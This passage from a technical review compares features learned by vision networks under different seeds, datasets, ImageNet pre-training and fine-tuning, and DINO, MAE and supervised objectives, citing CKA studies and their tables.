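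The similarity between two runs also depended on which property the networks were trained to classify. It was 0.624 for two networks trained on shape, 0.408 for two trained on texture, the harder task, and 0.619 for two untrained networks. Researchers who want to correct a comparison for the effect of the seed therefore need to measure that effect in networks with the same task as the ones under study.

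In photographs, several properties often predict the same label. Hermann and Lampinen imitated this with images in which two properties were perfectly correlated, so that either alone was enough to classify every image. When the two properties were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained networks and shape much less so. When they were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. In some layers, the less decodable property was harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label. In each pair, the property that was more decodable after training had also been more decodable in untrained networks.

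When the second property agreed with the label only part of the time, its decodability generally stayed at or fell below the untrained level. It rose slightly only once the agreement reached 90%.

A network may rely more on a less accurate clue if that clue is easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen tested this without images, using lists of 32 zeros and ones and a small fully connected network. One half of each list held an easy clue, which a single linear layer could read. The other half held a hard clue, which required a nonlinear combination of several entries. The hard clue's accuracy in predicting the label was fixed at 90%, but the network relied more on the easy clue when that clue was only 80% accurate. The hard clue could be reliably decoded from the network only when the network was using it.

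These results suggest how changing the training images could alter a network's features even when the classes stay the same. If new photographs break the link between a bird and its usual background, the background stops being a useful clue, and the network may have to represent the bird's plumage more strongly. Likewise, in the experiment by Kondapaneni and colleagues, only the network for which the planted pink square marked a species learned a concept for it. The random halves of CIFAR-100 could not have had such an effect, because both contained nearly the same mix of objects, backgrounds and everything else.

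### Do the features follow the image distribution?

Networks trained on disjoint random halves of a dataset learn similar features, which suggests that features depend little on which examples are drawn from a given distribution. But these networks also shared their labels and architecture, so the result doesn't show that features depend only on the distribution of images, meaning how often each kind of image occurs. On ColorShapeDigit800K, the choice of labels alone can make the difference between almost no similarity and a similarity of 0.65. It is safer to conclude that features depend on the distribution of images and labels together, at least for the features that CKA detects. None of these experiments kept the labels fixed while switching to a truly different distribution of images, such as drawings of the same objects.

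There is a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. In a typical classifier, the probability of class k for an image x is proportional to exp(wₖ · f(x)), where f(x) holds the last layer's activations and wₖ is that class's weights. (The offsets add only a constant.) Suppose a second classifier, with activations g(x) and weights vₖ, has learned exactly the same probabilities from different images. The ratio between any two classes must then be the same in both, so for each class k other than the first,

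(wₖ − w₁) · f(x) = (vₖ − v₁) · g(x).

If the number of independent equations is at least the number of units in f, solving them gives f(x) as a linear function of g(x). Two networks that had both learned the true probabilities would therefore have the same features up to a linear transformation, no matter how much their training samples differed.

Neither condition holds very well in practice. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that practical models rarely assign exactly equal likelihoods to the data. The networks discussed here also have too few classes. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 units in its last layer, but K classes supply only K − 1 equations, which is 9 for CIFAR-10, 99 for CIFAR-100 and 199 for TinyImageNet. Even if two of these networks agreed on every probability, most directions in their last layers could still differ. The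 theory also allows features to differ by any linear transformation, which can lower CKA. It gives a reason to expect some agreement between networks trained on disjoint samples, but it doesn't predict 0.45 or any other particular score.

Rare features are the most likely to depend on individual images. Suppose 5 of the 500 training photographs in CIFAR-100's hamster class show a hamster on a wheel. If the photographs are split randomly in half, the chance that all five land in the same half is about 6%. Otherwise, each network has between one and four examples to learn from. One network might learn to detect the wheel while the other doesn't, but a feature active on 1% of one class would barely affect a similarity score for the whole layer. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both the easy and the hard clue had representations that closely resembled those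 of networks trained on the easy clue alone, so a similarity score can mostly reflect the easy features. Extracting concepts from the networks trained on disjoint halves, for instance with RSVC, would test whether the rarer and harder features also appear in both.

The evidence from larger models is more mixed. A later version of the study, Vu, Li and colleagues' *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), adds diffusion models, which generate images, and large language models. The first version reported the trend in "nearly all" models and datasets, but the later one more cautiously reports a positive association in "many" settings, with clear evidence for image and text classification and weaker trends for text generation. This makes it less likely that the effect of shared data is limited to small ResNets, though the effect may not be equally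 large in small and large models.

The choice of test images also limits how far this result generalizes. Ciernik and colleagues measured similarity between large vision models on many image datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were more consistently so on others when the models were self-supervised than when they were trained on image classification. The ResNet-18s trained on disjoint halves are classifiers, so their similarity scores on CIFAR-100 photographs are a weaker guide to how they would compare on street scenes or medical images than scores for self-supervised models would be.

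## What does starting from ImageNet weights do to the features a model ends up with?

Two networks that start from the same ImageNet weights end up with more similar features than two networks trained from scratch, especially in early layers. Comparing two networks fine-tuned from the same weights shows the effect of that shared starting point. To see whether pre-training leads to different features, a fine-tuned network can be compared with one trained from scratch on the same images. The baseline for both comparisons is a pair of networks trained from scratch with different seeds.

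### Similarity with and without a shared start

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, made both comparisons with ResNet-50 networks. They used 50,000 training images from each of four sources. One was CheXpert, a set of chest x-rays, which the networks had to check for five conditions. The others were photographs, clip art and quick drawings from DomainNet, which covers the same 345 kinds of object in each style. For the x-rays, the CKA scores in the first layer and in the four stages (groups of layers) that follow were:

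| Pair of networks | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original ImageNet network | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

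The two networks fine-tuned on x-rays were more similar to each other than either was to the ImageNet network, so their shared starting weights don't fully explain the similarity. In stage 1, each had a CKA of about 0.46 with the ImageNet network. Since CKA is a cosine, they would have a CKA of about 0.46 × 0.46, or 0.21, with each other if they had moved away from the ImageNet network in unrelated directions. Their CKA was 0.82, so fine-tuning on the same x-rays must have changed both networks in much the same way. The pattern was less regular for networks fine-tuned on clip art. In stage 4, each had a CKA of about 0.50 with the ImageNet network, but only 0.12 with the other.

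The near-zero scores in the lower half of the table are doubtful, because Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA and found that networks with different seeds have similar early layers. Neyshabur and colleagues used a version of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, and this may have contributed to the low scores. The order of the pairs is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. In stage 4, the fine-tuned pair scores only twice as high as the mixed pair.

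### One low-loss region

The weights of the fine-tuned networks also stayed close together. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. On x-rays, the gap was much smaller, 200 compared with 255.

Distance alone doesn't show whether two networks are variants of one solution, so Neyshabur and colleagues also tested the networks that lie between them. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the two lists of weights, each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a new network with the weights

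(1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂.

At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. A sharp drop in accuracy somewhere along this line is called a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks trained from scratch but generally none between networks fine-tuned from the same weights. Some of the in-between networks were slightly better than the two at the ends.

They describe the fine-tuned networks as lying in one basin. A basin is a convex region of weight space, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The definition requires a straight line because earlier studies had found that a curved path of low loss can connect almost any two trained networks. The loss, which measures how wrong a network's outputs are, must be nearly constant inside the basin and higher just outside it. For DomainNet photographs, the average test error in the basin was 21.1%,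 and networks in it differed from this figure by at most 0.38 percentage points on average.

The order of the units explains why averaging usually fails. Suppose one network has a stripe unit followed by a wheel unit, and another has them in reverse order. Averaging their weights produces two identical units, each half stripes and half wheels, which respond the same way to a zebra and a car. Starting both networks from the same weights puts their units in the same order, but this is not enough to prevent a barrier. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs from scratch, starting from identical random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller than starting from different ones.

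According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight low-loss path between two networks typically requires either a shared early part of training or a reordering of one network's units to match the other's. Pre-training provides the shared early part, and its effect extends to networks fine-tuned on different images. When Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the weights of networks fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles, such as clip art and photographs, accuracy rose in the middle of the path between them.

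Two networks in the same basin can still have different features. The networks fine-tuned on x-rays had no barrier between them, but their CKA in stage 4 was only 0.16.

### Reused features or well-scaled weights?

Pre-trained weights could help a network without supplying any useful features. To separate this kind of benefit from feature reuse, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the DomainNet images into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling large blocks leaves some parts of objects recognisable, while shuffling single pixels destroys every shape and texture and preserves only the set of pixel values.

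As the images were shuffled in smaller blocks, the accuracy advantage of pre-training shrank on photographs and clip art but not on quick drawings. It should shrink if it comes from reused features. Fine-tuned networks also learned at about the same speed on shuffled images, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute these remaining benefits to "low-level statistics" of the data.

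Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, had found a similar benefit by changing the weights instead of the images. They drew random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights, which keeps their scale but destroys the features. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs of the retina to detect a diabetic eye disease, and measured AUC, the chance that the network ranks a diseased eye above one without the disease. With 10,000 training images, AUC was 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled random weights and 94.8% from the real ImageNet weights. Most of the gain in this case therefore came from the scale of the weights.

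Better accuracy after pre-training is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept ImageNet features. The features have to be compared directly.

### Which layers keep ImageNet features?

Raghu and colleagues used CCA to compare each layer before and after training on about 250,000 retinal photographs. Networks that started from ImageNet weights stayed more similar to their starting point than those that started from random weights, but mainly in the lowest two layers or stages. Consistent with this, when they copied only some of the ImageNet weights, the lowest layers accounted for most of the gain in training speed.

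They also trained pairs of networks from the same ImageNet weights and pairs from different random weights. In ResNet-50's first layer, CCA was 0.87 for the pairs with a shared start and 0.65 for the others. In the last block, the scores were 0.31 and 0.28, so the shared start made almost no difference there. The CCA scores fall with depth, as the CKA scores do, but the gap between the two kinds of pair is far smaller than with CKA, perhaps because CCA ignores more differences.

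A layer can resemble its starting point after training simply because the network is larger than the task requires. ResNet-50's early layers changed little during training even when they started from random weights. A much smaller convolutional network changed more. Training erased some of the striped edge filters it had inherited from ImageNet, and the network didn't learn such filters when trained from scratch.

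Raghu and colleagues concluded that pre-training brings little benefit on these medical tasks beyond the scale of the weights and a few early layers. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) showed that this conclusion depends on the dataset and the architecture. It compared ImageNet weights with ordinary random weights and with random weights of the right scale on five medical datasets. The results below are for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and ResNet-50, which has a similar number of weights. The datasets use different measures of performance, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

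| Dataset (number of images) | Network | Random | Random, ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (3,662) | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Skin photographs (about 25,000) | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest x-rays (224,316) | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

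For ResNet-50 on chest x-rays, ImageNet weights make almost no difference, which agrees with *Transfusion*. They matter much more on the skin photographs, which resemble ImageNet most closely, and on small datasets. DeiT-S benefits from them on every dataset. A convolutional network's design builds in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels are related, while a transformer has to learn them. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that even the largest medical datasets are too small for DeiT-S to learn features as good as those from ImageNet.

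Which layers keep their ImageNet features also depends on the architecture. Matsoukas and colleagues copied the ImageNet weights up to a chosen depth and gave the remaining layers random weights of the right scale. DeiT-S gained most from copying the early layers. ResNet-50 gained a little from every layer on small datasets and hardly anything from any layer on large ones. CKA between features before and after fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. It was highest in DeiT-S's early and middle layers and across most of ResNet-50, except the last layers. With more training data, the features of both models started to change closer to the input.

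Larger models gained slightly more from ImageNet weights, but the pattern within each architecture stayed the same. Feature reuse therefore seems to depend more on architecture and data than on model size.

Matsoukas and colleagues found that convolutional networks started from ImageNet weights and those started from rescaled random weights learned similar features in all but the final layers. This conflicts with the near-zero CKA that Neyshabur and colleagues report between fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch. If Matsoukas and colleagues are right, a convolutional network can often learn similar features without pre-training, and a feature it keeps from ImageNet may be one it would have learned anyway.

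### Pre-training can swap one misleading cue for another

Similar layers may still contribute differently to predictions. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two training procedures by the training images that the resulting models rely on. If one model recognises a bird by its colour and another by its shape, removing yellow birds from the training data should affect the first model more.

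For each test image, ModelDiff estimates how much every training image matters:

1. It trains thousands of networks, each on a random half of the training set, and records how strongly each network favours the correct class of the test image.
2. It predicts this value with a linear regression on which training images were included. The regression gives each training image a weight, and the list of weights is called a datamodel.
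3. It repeats this for the second training procedure and scales all the lists to length 1.
4. It subtracts from the first procedure's list the part that points in the same direction as the second's, and looks for patterns that recur in the remainders across test images.

Suppose there are only two training images, a yellow bird and a brown bird with the same shape as the test bird. The weights on these images are (0.8, 0.6) for networks trained from scratch and (0, 1) for pre-trained ones. The shared part is 0.6 × (0, 1), and subtracting it from the from-scratch weights leaves (0.8, 0), so only the networks trained from scratch rely on the yellow bird. A person then looks at the test images with the largest remainders, guesses which feature they share, and adds that feature to other images to see whether the predictions change.

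Shah and colleagues applied this to Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Its 4,795 training images were made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The team trained 50,000 ResNet-50 networks starting from ImageNet weights and 50,000 from scratch. Average accuracy was 89% with ImageNet weights and about 64% without them.

ModelDiff identified two candidate cues, yellow for networks trained from scratch and human faces in the background for pre-trained ones. Adding a 40-by-40-pixel yellow square raised average confidence in "landbird" by 12% in networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% in pre-trained ones. Adding a face raised that confidence by up to 4% in pre-trained networks and had no significant effect in networks trained from scratch. These are averages over 500 networks per training procedure, so random variation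 from a single seed can't explain them.

Pre-training therefore made the networks rely less on one misleading cue and more on another. But the networks trained from scratch were poor classifiers, so part of the difference may come from how little they had learned. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would separate this from the effect of the ImageNet features.

Shah and colleagues also compared networks by the cosine similarity of their datamodels. By this measure, ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more similar to ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on ImageNet than to ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch or pre-trained on synthetic images. On this task, pre-training affected similarity more than the choice between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did.

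### How much survives fine-tuning in newer models?

Recent studies give very different answers, partly because they measure different things. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning lowered the CKA between the fine-tuned and original CLIP models to 0.40. An SAE trained on the original model largely stopped working on the fine-tuned one. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the two models, kept the CKA at 0.83.

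By contrast, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that concepts already present in CLIP explained most of the improvement on common tasks. But they studied prompt-based adaptation, which adds a few learned inputs and normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. The two results are compatible if full fine-tuning changes the features themselves, while prompts can only change how the model uses them.

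*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which fine-tuning reduces the number of dimensions a representation uses, but nearly all the remaining dimensions come from pre-training. In the paper's ResNet experiments, this pattern was clearer under some settings than others. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) finds that weights and features change less when the pre-training dataset resembles the new one.

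*CERSA* (2026) reports that the main directions of the attention weights in the vision transformer ViT-Large hardly changed after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The model's features may still have changed substantially, because small weight changes in many layers can add up to a large change in the activations.

Even a direct comparison of activations can miss a change in concepts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that, in language models, the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96, while the similarity between their SAE coefficients fell as low as 0.557. A large constant part of the activations could produce such a gap. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second unit's activation has changed sign.

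*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared four versions of a robot-control model, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks. Their cosine similarities were at least 0.998 in a middle layer and 0.973 to 0.992 in a late one. These scores are also too coarse to show that the versions share their individual concepts.

Most of these studies found that later layers change more than earlier layers. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, saw this in 189 of 190 standard fine-tuning runs on language models. Later layers also tend to receive larger updates, so Billa repeated some runs with updates of the same relative size in every layer. The trend then disappeared in some architectures but not others. Nobody seems to have run the same control on vision models.

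### When is a shared concept an independent finding?

Suppose two bird classifiers, fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, both have a concept for hooked beaks. If the ImageNet network already had that concept, both classifiers could have inherited it. Finding it in both would then show that it survived fine-tuning twice, but not that the two networks learned it independently. This limitation applies to the ImageNet-initialised ResNet-18 and the fine-tuned DINO pair in Kondapaneni and colleagues' experiments.

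To check whether both classifiers inherited the concept, researchers can look for it in the ImageNet network before fine-tuning. If it is missing, both classifiers must have learned it from the bird photographs. That is stronger evidence, but the classifiers still don't provide two independent results, because the same starting weights can lead fine-tuning towards the same new features. The networks fine-tuned on x-rays changed in similar ways, but nobody has tested whether they would still do so if they started from two different sets of ImageNet weights.

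One way to test this is to repeat the ImageNet training for every run and then fine-tune each network. Raghu and colleagues mention this design but reused one set of weights because that is standard practice. A concept that recurs across separate pre-training runs doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, although it may still depend on the ImageNet photographs. Changing the architecture doesn't remove that dependence either, since the pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks in the Waterbirds experiment both responded to human faces.

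Training from scratch removes the influence of ImageNet, but a small dataset may not be enough to learn the concept. If a network with 64% accuracy has no concept for hooked beaks, that is only weak evidence that a better network would need ImageNet to learn one.

Starting from the same weights is less of a problem when two networks differ. If one fine-tuned network has a concept that is truly absent from the other, the difference must have arisen during fine-tuning, because the networks were identical beforehand except for any new final layer.

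## Do DINO, MAE and supervised training lead to the same features?

DINO, MAE and supervised training lead to clearly different features, even in vision transformers with the same architecture trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The two self-supervised methods, DINO and MAE, differ most in how their attention layers combine patches and in how easily a classifier can predict an object's class from the final layer. Fine-tuning an MAE model with labels removes much of this difference.

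### What each method rewards

DINO gives a network different views of one photograph and rewards it for producing matching outputs. It uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. A training step works like this:

1. DINO cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph, usually 224 and 96 pixels wide. It alters them at random, for example by mirroring them, changing their colours or blurring them.
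2. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them. Each copy turns a crop into a long list of scores.
3. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It first divides them by a small number, the temperature, which widens the gaps between them.
4. For each pair of different crops, the loss is −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ, where tₖ and sₖ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for entry k. The loss is low if the student puts its probability where the teacher does.
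5. Gradient descent updates the student. The teacher's new weights are an average of its old weights (99.6%) and the student's weights (0.4%).

The two copies could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so no entry can dominate for every image. The low temperature prevents the opposite failure, in which all entries become equally likely. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 1, but 0.81 and 0.19 at a temperature of 0.07.

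Suppose DINO's student gets a small crop showing a blue jay's beak, and the teacher gets a large crop showing the whole bird. The student has to match the teacher's output, which favours features that identify the bird over features that record its position, its exact colour or the direction it faces, because these change from crop to crop. If the jay is standing on a lawn, most crops also contain grass, so the training doesn't push the student to discard the background.

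MAE hides most of a photograph and trains the network to fill in the rest. It cuts the photograph into 196 patches, hides 147 of them at random and runs the transformer on the remaining 49. A smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the 49 results along with a placeholder for each hidden position, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches,

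(1/|M|) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ holds the real pixel values of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones. After pre-training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the first transformer.

To fill in a missing piece of the jay's wing, the network needs to represent where the visible parts are, which way the bird faces and what pattern its feathers have. Mirroring the photograph mirrors the correct answer, so the network has to represent orientation. Recognising the species helps only if it improves the pixel predictions. The loss sets no target for the class token, so it doesn't directly train that token to summarise the whole image.

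Supervised training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Every photograph labelled "jay" has the same target, whatever the bird's pose or surroundings, so the network can discard any difference between two jays, though the loss doesn't force it to. DINO only matches the network's outputs for crops of the same photograph, so it never directly rewards giving two different jays the same output.

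### Matching views against rebuilding pixels

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared three base-size vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet, one each with DINO, MAE and MoCo-v3. MoCo-v3 is a transformer version of MoCo that, like DINO, matches views of one image. The paper computed CKA between the models' layers on 1,024 images, correcting for the bias that small samples cause.

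DINO and MoCo-v3 had very similar representations in their early and middle layers but diverged in the last three of their 12 blocks. MAE differed from both, starting early in the network. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs, and its remaining layers resembled their second half.

The random seed probably can't explain why MAE's features differ from those of DINO and MoCo-v3. DINO and MoCo-v3 also came from separate training runs, with different losses and augmentations, but their features were still much more similar to each other than to MAE's. Shekhar and colleagues also pre-trained their own copies of all three models to check that the pattern held.

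MoCo-v3 and MAE differed most in their attention layers and in their normalisation layers, which rescale each patch's list of activations. The representations in MoCo-v3's early and middle attention layers did not resemble those in any of MAE's attention layers. The fully connected layers were much more alike. This suggests that models trained with the two methods combine information across the image differently, but do much of the processing within each patch in a similar way.

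DINO and MAE both hide part of the image from the network, DINO by using small crops and MAE by masking patches. To test whether masking causes MAE's peculiarities, Shekhar and colleagues examined Masked Siamese Networks, which mask patches as MAE does but learn by matching views instead of predicting pixels. These networks' representations were much closer to those of DINO and MoCo-v3 than to MAE's, so the prediction target seems to matter more than the masking.

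In the same study, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that both learned by matching views were more alike than two vision transformers, one trained to match views and the other to rebuild pixels. The method therefore mattered more than the architecture in this comparison. The evidence that this also holds for MAE is weaker. When the layers compared were at similar depths, a masked-autoencoder transformer was about as similar to a convolutional network trained in the same way as to a view-matching transformer. The shared method gave higher similarity only between layers at different depths.

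### Information in the final layer

Shekhar and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict ImageNet labels from each model's class token, leaving the model itself unchanged. They used the final layer alone, the final layer with the most helpful earlier one, and all layers together:

| Model | Final layer | Final and best earlier layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
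| MoCo-v3 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| MAE | 67.7% | 69.5% | 70.1% |

Giving the classifier earlier layers as well as the final one helps MAE but barely changes the results for DINO and MoCo-v3. Giving it a second copy of the final layer didn't help MAE, so the improvement doesn't come from having more inputs. A classifier with three nonlinear layers also gained 1.3 percentage points on MAE's final layer, compared with less than half a point for the best deeper classifiers on DINO and MoCo-v3. MAE therefore holds some class information in earlier layers, and some in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Both improvements still leave it well behind DINO.

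MAE's low accuracy doesn't mean that its final layer contains less information overall. Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to recreate a photograph from only a model's final representation. Each attempt starts from different random noise, so details that vary between attempts are probably missing from the representation. With DINO or MoCo-v3, the recreated animal sometimes faced the opposite way from the original. With MAE, it always faced the same way in the published samples. This is expected, because only DINO and MoCo-v3 reward a network for ignoring mirroring.

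Orientation and position matter more for finding objects in an image than for naming them. Shekhar and colleagues tested this by training a detector on top of each unchanged model, using MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The scores are average precision, which rewards a detector for finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them:

| Model | All objects | Large objects | Small objects |
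|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | 28.8 | 40.2 | 15.5 |
| DINO | 32.6 | 44.1 | 19.9 |
| DINO without small crops | 30.0 | 40.8 | 17.6 |

MAE beats MoCo-v3 overall because it does better on small objects. Standard DINO beats both. Shekhar and colleagues attribute DINO's lead to its mixture of large and small crops. Without the small crops, its score drops by 2.6 points, leaving it 0.3 points behind MAE. A difference between one DINO model and one MAE model may therefore reflect details of the training recipe as well as the objective.

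Studies of attention support the idea that view matching favours information from the whole image. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that view-matching models attend to larger-scale patterns and rely more on shape, while models that rebuild hidden patches rely more on texture. According to Shekhar and colleagues, it also found that attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) were less diverse in view-matching models. Training on a simple weighted sum of the two objectives worked better than training on either alone, which suggests that their features partly complement each other.

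Some attention patterns appear under every objective. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that vision transformers trained with and without labels have heads that attend to the neighbouring patch in one fixed direction, such as the patch to the left. But the models processed local and global information in different orders.

### Fine-tuning brings MAE closer to DINO

Shekhar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet with labels. The fine-tuned MAE model became highly similar to the pre-trained versions of MoCo-v3 and DINO, which were trained without labels. The attention and normalisation layers, where MAE had differed most, became the most similar. The fully connected layers became more similar in the early and middle blocks but less similar in the late ones.

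Fine-tuning also moved class information into MAE's final layer. Adding earlier layers no longer helped the linear classifier, and the image generator now produced animals facing either way. MAE's attention weights moved fairly directly towards their final values, more so than those of DINO and MoCo-v3.

The pre-training method may therefore matter less for two fine-tuned models than for two models that haven't been fine-tuned. This is relevant to Kondapaneni and colleagues' results, because they used RSVC to compare DINO and MAE bird classifiers that had both been fine-tuned. However, Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned on more than a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, for 100 passes through the data. Fine-tuning on a smaller set of bird photographs might preserve more of the difference between the pre-trained models.

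The models can still perform differently after fine-tuning. When Shekhar and colleagues trained the whole detector on MS-COCO, including the vision transformer, MAE scored 51.6, MoCo-v3 48.8 and DINO 47.7, although DINO had done best when the transformer was frozen.

### Why another study groups DINO with MAE

Vielhaben and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used the concept-based Rand index described earlier to compare DINO, MAE, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, all with the same base-size architecture. DINO and MAE were more similar to each other than to CLIP or the supervised model. Early layers were more alike than late ones in every pair.

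Both studies can be right, because they compared DINO and MAE with different models. DINO could be most similar to MoCo-v3, less similar to MAE and least similar to CLIP and the supervised model. Shekhar and colleagues didn't include CLIP or a model trained only with labels, and Vielhaben and colleagues didn't include any view-matching method other than DINO. Walmer and colleagues also found a non-trivial similarity between models that rebuild images and contrastive models, which fits this order.

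The fine-tuning result fits less well with the idea that labels lead to features unlike DINO's, because fine-tuning MAE with labels made it more like DINO. But a fine-tuned MAE model may differ from one trained with labels from the start, and the two studies looked at different parts of the models.

Vielhaben and colleagues averaged one group of 16 patches from each image for their main comparison. In view-matching models, much of the class information collects in the class token during the last blocks, which doesn't happen in MAE. Shekhar and colleagues found a smaller difference in class information between the models when they excluded the class token. Comparing only patches would therefore miss part of the difference between DINO and MAE. Vielhaben and colleagues also took their activations from the fully connected part of each block, where MoCo-v3 and MAE had been relatively similar.

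The Rand index adds a further complication, because it can be high by chance. Suppose two models each sort the same patches into k equally large groups, with no relation between the two sortings. A pair of patches falls into the same group with probability 1/k in each model, so the models agree on a share of pairs equal to

(1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)².

Two random groupings of the same items into 10 equal groups agree on about 82% of pairs, and with 100 groups they agree on about 98%. Vielhaben and colleagues used a version of this measure that allows partial membership, so these numbers don't apply to it, but the number of concepts can still affect the score. Their clustering also varies between runs. In late layers, two runs on the same model's activations had an alignment of only about 0.84 for most of the models, so small differences between pairs of models in these layers are hard to interpret.

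The individual concepts are informative even if the total score is uncertain. In the sixth block, DINO and MAE shared concepts for blurriness, zebra stripes and hedgehog spines. Concepts without a close match in the other model included a complex fine-grained structure, a vertical texture and something like fog or a fountain. Nearly all of these describe texture or structure rather than whole objects, so DINO and MAE already differ in some fairly simple features halfway through the network.

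In the eleventh block, DINO, MAE and CLIP placed related concepts near one another. DINO and MAE, for example, grouped necks, shoulders and legs together. The supervised model's concepts were less organised by meaning, although they matched the ImageNet labels more closely. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training with labels may push similar classes apart so that the model doesn't confuse them. The comparison of how the models organise concepts relies largely on looking at maps of the concepts. CLIP also differs from the other models in both its training images and its objective.

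Running both measures on all five kinds of model, with the same layers and tokens, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Families of vision models

A larger comparison supports the split between DINO and MAE. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha et al., 2025) compared 35 models pre-trained on ImageNet's 1,000-class dataset. It applied seven similarity measures, mostly to the last layer before the output, and tested how well each measure separated model families defined by architecture and training method.

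The main score, d′, is the average similarity between models in the same family minus the average similarity between models in different families, divided by the typical spread of those similarities. For example, if the two averages are 0.8 and 0.5, and both sets of similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 |
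| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Measures that allow more mixing between units separate the families less well. Models from different families may therefore contain much of the same linearly accessible information but arrange images differently and spread that information differently across their units. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weaker separation reflects real agreement between the families or a limitation of the flexible measures.

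To combine the seven measures, Wu and colleagues turned each into a network of models, with stronger links between more similar models. They repeatedly updated each network using the others, giving weight to each model's five nearest neighbours, so links that were strong under several measures became stronger. In the combined network, ResNets trained with DINO, MoCo and two other self-supervised methods grouped with DINO vision transformers rather than with supervised ResNets, so learning without labels affected how these ResNets grouped more than their architecture did.

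In Wu and colleagues' results, the MAE models are an exception to the abstract's claim that all self-supervised models group together. They grouped with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas from transformers, and Swin, a transformer with design ideas from convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues suggest that training a model to rebuild images and modernising its architecture lead to similar representations, but they don't test this explanation. The grouping only means that these models were more like one another than like the rest.

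The combined network separated the families much more sharply than any single measure did, with a d′ of 11.84. Part of this increase is expected, because the method strengthens links between close neighbours and weakens the others. This makes the groups easier to see, but the higher score doesn't mean the underlying features are three times as different.

### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 add

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors to DINO, trained on many more images. DINOv2 also trains the network to predict the teacher's features for hidden patches, so it combines view matching with a form of masking.

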